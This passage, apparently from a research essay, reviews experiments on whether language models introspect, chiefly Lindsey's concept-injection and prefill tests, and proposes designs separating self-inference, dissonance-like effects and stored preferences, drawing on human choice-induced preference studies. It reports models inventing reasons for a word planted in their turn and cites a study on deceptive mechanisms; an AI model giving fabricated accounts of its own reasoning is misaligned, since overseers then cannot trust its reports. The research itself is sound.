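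In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that a patient who learns he has a fever by reading a thermometer would meet this definition. For introspection, they require the model to learn about its state more reliably than a third party could with equal or less computation. A model that infers what it believes from its own earlier words, as in Bem's theory, would meet the lightweight definition, but it would fail the stricter one if another model could reach the same conclusion just as reliably from the same words.

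In one experiment, two GPT and two Gemini models wrote a factual or a "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged their own temperature. The models nearly always said it was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the true setting. They were no more accurate than other models that saw the prompt and the sentence.

A model estimating its own temperature setting is a good illustration of inference from one's own words, but an unfair test of privileged access. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores, so the setting leaves no direct trace in the model's internal activity. The model can only infer it from the sampled tokens, as any other reader can. A model could have privileged access to an attitude stored in its weights, because that attitude does affect the activity that produces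 the report.

### Disowning a word

The best evidence that a model can use more than the transcript comes from an experiment on prefills. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to read a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and immediately say what word came to mind. He then filled in the assistant turn himself with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asked whether the model had meant to say that word or it was an accident. The model typically said it was an accident.

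This denial proves little on its own, since anyone reading the transcript would find "bread" an odd response to a painting. Lindsey therefore changed the model's internal activity without changing the text, a method he calls concept injection. To find a pattern of activity that represents bread, he recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for a hundred other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity as it processed the sentence about the painting, before the word "bread" appeared.

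With the pattern added, the model more often claimed it had meant to say "bread" and made up reasons for having thought of bread. In one case the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it, though Lindsey still counted the response as accepting the word.

The experiment depends on the fact that a language model's activity at each token can reflect only that token and earlier ones. The activity at the sentence therefore cannot reflect the prefilled word that follows, but it can reflect what the model was likely to say next. When the model later answers the question about the accident, its attention heads can draw on this stored activity and compare it with the word that appeared.

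Lindsey used several controls to test whether the model was making such a comparison:

- The transcript was the same with and without the injection, so the change in the answer must have come from the internal activity.
- Injecting a different, randomly chosen word did not have the same effect. The pattern had to match the prefilled word, so a general disturbance cannot explain the result.
- Injecting the matching pattern only after the prefilled word, while the model read the user's question, did not have a similar effect. A general urge to talk about bread at the time of answering is therefore not enough.
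- Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence while the pattern was present, to make sure that the injection was not simply overwriting the text.

Together, these results suggest that the model checks the word against an earlier internal state, not only the text. The injection makes the model's answer wrong, because the model identifies a word it did not write as its own. The check seems to depend only on whether the word fits what the model was prepared to say.

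In an ordinary chat, without injected patterns, the model still has no memory of what it wrote apart from the transcript. It may have an advantage over an outsider because it can calculate what a model with its own weights would probably have said.

### How far the result goes

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, along with variants trained to avoid refusals. He used 50 random sentence-word pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, though many other models showed it to a lesser degree. In Opus 4.1, it appeared only when he injected the pattern within a certain range of layers, and it peaked slightly over halfway through the network.

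Those smaller effects are weak evidence. To compare models, Lindsey took the largest drop in denials across five injection strengths and many layers. With 50 trials per condition, chance can easily produce a difference of ten percentage points if the rate is near one half, and picking the largest of many differences exaggerates it further. He partly offset this by measuring the drop against whichever control had the fewest denials. The results for Opus 4.1 are more convincing because the later injection provides a direct comparison.

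Another explanation is possible even for Opus 4.1. The injection might have made the model interpret the sentence about the painting as related to bread. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, but "bread" would seem a natural response from anyone. Researchers could test this by attributing the word to another person and asking the model whether that person had said it by accident. If the injection made the model equally willing to accept that the other person intended the word, the model would be judging whether the word fits the sentence, not whether it had meant to say it. Lindsey recognizes a range of possibilities between recalculating a likely answer from the text and consulting an earlier intention.

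He also warns that the injections put models in a situation that never occurs in training, that the patterns may carry meanings besides the intended one, and that the mechanism may be narrow. He acknowledges that he used only one or a few prompts for each experiment. He writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and does not claim that the mechanism amounts to human-like self-awareness.

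The paper's most quoted figure comes from a separate experiment, in which Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. This ability differs from disowning a prefill, and in Opus 4.1 it worked best with injections in a later layer, about two thirds of the way through the model.

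### Replications and criticisms

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 concerns injected thoughts, so it supports or weakens the prefill result only indirectly. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts, with 100 trials for each. The model detected 38.2% of injections on average. It detected 55 concepts, including garlic and thunderstorms, in at least 90% of trials, but never detected 63 others, including irony and mirrors. The researchers found no false alarms and traced the ability to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Suppressing the internal patterns that make the model refuse requests improved detection by about 50%, so a model may be able to detect more than it normally reports.

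Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who had argued for the stricter definition of introspection, repeated Lindsey's test on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They found that models could detect that something was unusual without identifying what it was. That kind of detection can't explain the prefill result, which depended on whether the injected concept matched the word. But the finding casts doubt on whether models have a general ability to read their own thoughts.

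*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no successes in 400 trials. Commenters debate whether apparent successes in other open models come from hints in the context and changes in how spread out the answers are. One commenter points out that results from open models cannot determine what happens in Claude.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to the prefill experiment, because the researchers injected a concept into a model's earlier activity and removed it before asking the model about it. The model detected about 40% of these injections, with very few false alarms, but only when it had first read a document explaining how such detection could work. A model can sometimes use traces of an earlier state, but it may need substantial prompting to report them.

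Tests of prefills without injections have a different weakness, because a model may be able to answer correctly from the transcript alone. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers told Llama 3.1 70B there was a 50% chance they had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to look for signs such as an abrupt change of style, which an outside reader could look for too. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models whether somebody had tampered with their earlier replies. If a model answers correctly, we still need to know whether a different model would do as well with the same transcript.

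Researchers disagree about privileged access more generally. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from new tests that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though performance varies by model and task. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) still describes the question as debated. Its experiments trained models to report internal signals, and the paper notes that the results neither support nor refute privileged access in models without such training.

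### Meaning a word and holding an attitude

Even if the prefill check works as Lindsey proposes, it may not catch a planted opinion. Suppose a model is judging whether it wrote something that appears in its turn. By Bayes' rule,

odds that it wrote the text = prior odds × P(text if the model wrote it) / P(text if somebody inserted it)

In this invented example, the prior odds are even. The person inserting text picks at random from 50 words or from seven ratings.

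| Text in the assistant turn | Probability if the model wrote it | Probability if somebody inserted it | Probability that the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bread", no injection | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% |
| "Bread", after the matching injection | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| A rating of 3 out of 7 | 15% | 14% | 51% |

The check easily exposes an absurd word, but it can't show whether a plausible rating is the model's own. A model could therefore reject "bread" as not its own and still accept a planted opinion that it would have given only occasionally. Wang and Koch planted some ratings that were improbable enough for such a check to expose, but they did not test whether their models could detect them.

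A speaker can also know that they meant to say something without believing it. The men in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment intended to say that the tasks were fun, though most had probably been bored. Similarly, GPT-4o wrote its essays about Putin, so a check on authorship would correctly identify them as its own without revealing what it thought of him. Such a check could even help a model make the kind of inference Bem described, by identifying which words in the transcript count as its own behaviour.

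## Experiments that separate inference from context and stored preferences

In their original studies, Lehr and colleagues varied whether GPT-4o was free to choose its essay, while Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay. Neither design varied both. A single experiment could do so and also keep the words of the essay the same. Neither group kept the words the same when testing the effect of choice.

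### One question in six conditions

Suppose researchers ask a model whether cities should make public transport free, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). All the essays argue in favour. The ratings in this table are invented.

| What comes before the question | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh context) | 4.0 |
| An essay in the user's message, credited to a stranger | 4.5 |
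| The same essay in an assistant turn, after a command to write it | 4.8 |
| An essay the model wrote on command | 4.7 |
| An essay the model wrote after the user said it could choose its side | 5.1 |
| Nothing, in another new chat afterwards | 4.0 |

Three subtractions give the effects:

content effect = stranger's essay − fresh context = 4.5 − 4.0 = 0.5

authorship effect = same essay as the model's own − stranger's essay = 4.8 − 4.5 = 0.3

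apparent choice effect = freely chosen essay − commanded essay = 5.1 − 4.7 = 0.4

The comparison for the authorship effect uses identical essays, but the rest of the conversation could still differ. A user who pastes in an essay may seem to agree with it, so the message should say that the user has no opinion. It should also say that the stranger was told to write the essay, in the same words used to tell the model. To measure the content effect, researchers also need a conversation with an essay on an unrelated subject, because any long exchange might change the rating a little.

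A more serious problem with the apparent choice effect is that the essays differ between the two prompts. Researchers can save all the essays and replay each one in an assistant turn after both prompts, instead of adjusting for another model's ratings of the essays, as Lehr and colleagues did. The example ratings for this test are also invented.

| | Replayed after a command | Replayed after an offer of free choice |
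|---|---|---|
| Essays written on command | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Essays written by free choice | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The offer of free choice adds 0.2 when the essays are the same (within each row). The freely written essays add another 0.2 when the prompt is the same (within each column), so half of the apparent choice effect came from the text of the essays.

If the software keeps no hidden reasoning or notes, replaying an essay gives the model exactly the input it had when it had just written the essay, so its answer distribution must be the same. The gap of 0.1 between the third and fourth rows of the first table therefore can't come from the act of writing. Both essays are in an assistant turn after the same command, so only the text differs. The model's own essay may have been less persuasive. The other essay may also have been less like something the model would write, and Lindsey's experiment with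 the word "bread" suggests that some models can detect this difference.

The last condition mainly checks that the two fresh contexts give the same result apart from sampling noise. If they don't, a memory feature may have carried information over, or the company may have updated the model. If the results match, whatever moved the ratings was in the context window, but the 4.0 rating counts as a stored preference only if it also stays about the same when the prompt is reworded.

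### Observers and firm views

To repeat Bem's test, researchers show the transcript to a different model as somebody else's conversation and ask what rating the assistant would give. How much this observer's predictions change between conditions matters more than their overall level, since an observer may expect every assistant to sound neutral.

Suppose the observer predicts 4.3 after a commanded essay and 4.9 after the same essay with free choice. The observer's gap is 0.6, while the model's own ratings differ by only 0.2. The model is discounting the commanded essay less than the observer does. If both gaps were 0.2, the model might be using only information that the observer also has.

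Some observers should also see the model's fresh-context ratings, to address critics' objection to Bem's test. A second copy of the model would be a useful additional observer. If the copy's predictions match the model's ratings and a different model's don't, something in the shared weights contributes to the match. That could be privileged access or just a shared assumption about how assistants behave.

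The researchers should repeat these experiments on topics where the model's fresh-context ratings hardly vary and on topics where they vary widely. An essay would probably move the weaker views further, but this wouldn't be good evidence of self-inference, because influences unrelated to belief follow the same pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured one such influence, how often an option's position decided a model's choice. Position decided the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons when one option was clearly better, in 14% when each option had advantages, and in 42% when the options were equally valuable. The average strength of the preference, in log odds, was 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 respectively.

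Comparing shifts in log odds is therefore better. Copying and Bem's formula each predict the same shift for firm and weak views, whereas dissonance theory predicts a larger shift when the essay contradicts a firm view.

The distance between the model's view and the essay's position can confound this comparison. In one experiment, Wang and Koch gave models arguments for particular ratings on moral dilemmas. The models' average ratings moved 30% to 50% of the way toward the recommended rating when it was within two points of their own, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. A fair test would therefore compare a topic on which the model always answers 2 with one on which its answers average 2 but vary widely.

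### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts if it is the only process at work. The third, fourth and fifth columns all use the same essay. "Related questions" are questions the essay never mentions, such as whether cities should also make museums free.

| Account | Essay credited to a stranger | Added shift when it is the model's own | Added shift with free choice | Related questions | Essay against a firm view | Observer's predictions |
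|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Shift | Little or none | None | Little change | Same shift in log odds | No reason to match |
| Inference about the speaker | Little shift | Yes | Yes, if the model discounts commands | Change | Same shift in log odds | Match |
| Bem-style self-inference | Little shift | Yes | Yes, if the model discounts commands | Change | Same shift in log odds | Match |
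| Analogue of dissonance | Little shift | Yes | Yes | Change only if it eases the conflict | Larger shift in log odds | Need not match |
| Stored preference | None | None | None | No change | None | Worse than the model's own report |

Several of these processes can operate in the same model. In the invented results, repetition could explain the content effect of 0.5, but it can't easily explain why free choice adds 0.2 when the essay's words are the same. Any shift shows that the model isn't only reading out a stored preference, though it could still start from one.

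A content effect can also arise because good arguments in the essay persuade the model, a possibility the table leaves out. Researchers could test this by translating the essay into another language and asking the question in English. This would preserve the arguments but give the model fewer words to copy. Persuasion should also change answers to related questions more than copying does.

Essays that contradict a firm view best separate dissonance from self-inference, because the two accounts predict much the same thing when the model has no clear view. Even with firm views, the test assumes that an essay is equally strong evidence on every topic. Wang and Koch's mixed results for planted ratings make that assumption doubtful.

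Inference about the speaker and Bem-style self-inference both involve judging the assistant as an observer would, so they lead to the same ratings. Their entries match in every column, and no behavioural test in this design can separate them. Asking the model whether the inferred view is really its own doesn't help, because the assistant in the transcript would presumably say yes in either case.

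Imitation of human writing is also hard to exclude, since it could reproduce the row for dissonance or for self-inference.

### When a choice reveals a preference

Offering a model a real choice creates another difficulty, because the choice also reveals what the model already preferred. Psychologists overlooked this problem for decades. In a type of experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, which psychologists took as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen objected in 2010, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, that the choice also shows which item the person had liked better all along.

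They illustrate the problem with fruit. A child rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, then picks the apple over the banana. There are six possible orders of preference, and three of them put the apple above the banana:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The child prefers the cherry to the banana in two of these three orderings. So if the child now chooses between the banana and the cherry, we should expect the banana a third of the time, even if the first choice changed nothing. In an experiment with stickers, four-year-olds picked the previously rejected option 37% of the time. The researchers had compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting an option made children like it less.

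To measure the problem, Chen and Risen had people rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some people made the choice after the first ranking and before the second. Others made it after both, too late to affect the rankings. The table shows how many places the chosen and rejected prints moved apart from the first ranking to the second.

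| | Choice between the rankings | Choice after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First study (80 people) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study (100 people) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Most of the movement in the first study, and about half in the second, also occurred when the choice came last. The difference between the groups was far from significant in the first study and just short of significant in the second (p = 0.06). Choosing may therefore have had some effect, but the traditional method would have greatly exaggerated it.

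Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, produced the same apparent preference change in simulated people whose preferences never changed. They added random noise to each rating, and ratings still rose for chosen items and fell for rejected ones. Ratings hardly changed after easy choices between a liked and a disliked item, as dissonance theory also predicts.

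Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the method always exaggerates in this direction. Alós-Ferrer and Shi found an error in the proof in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*. Their counterexample meets all of Chen and Risen's assumptions, but the items in it can move closer together. The claim does hold when the two items start with identical ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi therefore think the older findings still carry some information, but agree that the method is flawed.

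A solution is to make what people believe they chose independent of what they prefer. Sharot and colleagues (2010) led people to believe they had made choices that the experimenters had fixed in advance, and people still came to like the supposedly chosen options more. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. They too concluded that choices can affect later preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used this kind of swap with 50 people comparing pairs of text responses.

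A language model given the same prompt in every session starts each one with the same weights and input. If it argues for free transport in one session and against it in another, the only cause is the random draw that picks each token. The choice doesn't reflect any hidden difference between the sessions, so the sampling works like random assignment.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* used sampling to pick one of several options in a game and put the result in the history. The model's later preference followed that result in about 99% of the branches. Its explanations also followed the result, even though the option had been picked at random.

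But the selection problem returns when researchers combine results from different prompts. Suppose that under one wording a model argues in favour 80% of the time and gives a rating of 5 whichever side it argued. Under another wording it argues in favour 20% of the time and gives a rating of 3 whichever side it argued. If the researchers pool equal numbers of sessions from each wording, the average rating is 4.6 after essays in favour and 3.4 after essays against, even though the essays have no effect on the ratings.

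Researchers can prevent this false effect by assigning the choice at random within each wording. They prefill "I'll argue in favour" in half the sessions and "I'll argue against" in the other half. Both groups then average 4.0, and the effect disappears. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar substitution when they replaced Gemma's correct answer with a wrong one.

Refusals can cause the same bias. If researchers discard sessions when a model refuses to write the essay, the remaining data will come mostly from topics and wordings on which it was already willing to argue that side. They should report refusals separately, or replay the same essays on every topic whether or not the model would have written them.

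### Sessions, wordings and models

Researchers often treat each session with a model like a separate person. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), for example, ran 400 sessions on how two models choose between equally valuable currencies, and describes them as 100 "agents" per condition in each model. The analysis gives every agent its own starting level, as is normal with human participants. But more sessions only make the estimate for the same model and prompt more precise, as with GPT-4o's 900 conversations about Putin.

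The choice of wording can matter more than the number of sessions. If a choice effect varies from one wording to another, its standard error is roughly

√( σ_w² / W + 2σ_s² / N )

Here σ_w is the standard deviation of the effect across wordings, W is the number of wordings, σ_s is the standard deviation of the ratings within a condition, and N is the total number of sessions in each condition.

Suppose σ_w is 0.3, σ_s is 1 and N is 1,000. With one wording, the standard error is 0.30, so a choice effect of 0.2 could easily be a quirk of that wording. With twenty wordings and fifty sessions for each, the standard error falls to 0.08, although the total number of sessions is the same. A researcher who used one wording and ignored the variation between wordings would calculate a standard error of 0.045 and wrongly conclude that an effect of 0.2 was very unlikely to be due to chance.

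To gauge how much wording matters, Wang and Koch had GPT-4o reword a sample of their dilemmas in two ways and compared all three versions. The most probable rating differed between versions in a quarter to a half of the dilemmas, depending on the model, but the models still ranked the dilemmas in much the same order. In several analyses, Wang and Koch also grouped the data by dilemma, so that repeated trials on one dilemma did not count as independent evidence. An experiment on essays should do the same with topics and wordings.

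Any claim about language models in general also requires testing several models. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared the preferences of nine open models for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, but the models often disagreed. The choice of model made more difference than the wording of the prompt.

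The researchers should also record the whole answer distribution, because its shape can help reveal a shift and identify its cause. If a model copies a rating it has seen, the probability of that exact number should rise. When Wang and Koch argued for ratings at least four points from a model's own, the probability of the recommended number barely rose, but the models' average ratings still moved towards it, which literal copying doesn't explain well.

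Some companies don't let outsiders see their models' answer probabilities, so Wang and Koch estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's distribution from twenty answers per question. An answer with a 5% probability has about a 36% chance of never appearing in twenty attempts, so a sample this small can miss the early part of a shift.

### Measuring internal activity

Measuring a model's internal activity could help distinguish two processes that produce the same answers. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies requests such as "Give me a number between 1 and 30", where every number in the range is a valid answer. The researchers intervened inside models to change the models' favoured number, and traced a path that helps explain the change. They leave open how training produced the models' natural preferences. A favourite number is much simpler than an attitude, but the same approach could work for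 essays.

For example, researchers could run a model on the same essay twice, presenting it first as a stranger's and then as the model's own. They would copy some of the model's internal activity from the first run into the second and ask for a rating. If the rating fell from 4.8 towards 4.5, the copied activity would carry at least part of the authorship effect. Researchers could also switch off the attention heads that copy earlier text. If the authorship effect survived, it would probably not depend on those heads.

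To test for an analogue of dissonance, researchers would need to find activity that increases when the model has freely argued against its usual view and decreases once it has changed its rating. They would then suppress that activity before asking the question. If the choice effect disappeared and the content effect remained, the result would resemble Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment, in which students who could blame their tension on a pill did not change their attitudes. Suppressing other activity by the same amount should leave the choice effect in place. Otherwise, the first suppression might merely have disrupted the model.

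It is less clear what measurement would separate self-inference from inference about a character. Researchers could try to find the model's internal estimate of what the assistant thinks, change it, and see whether this affects anything besides the assistant's replies. For instance, they could have the model score arguments about public transport in the role of a neutral judge. If the scores changed, the inferred attitude would affect more than how the model plays the assistant. But the judge is also a character, and the model may simply give it some of the assistant's opinions.
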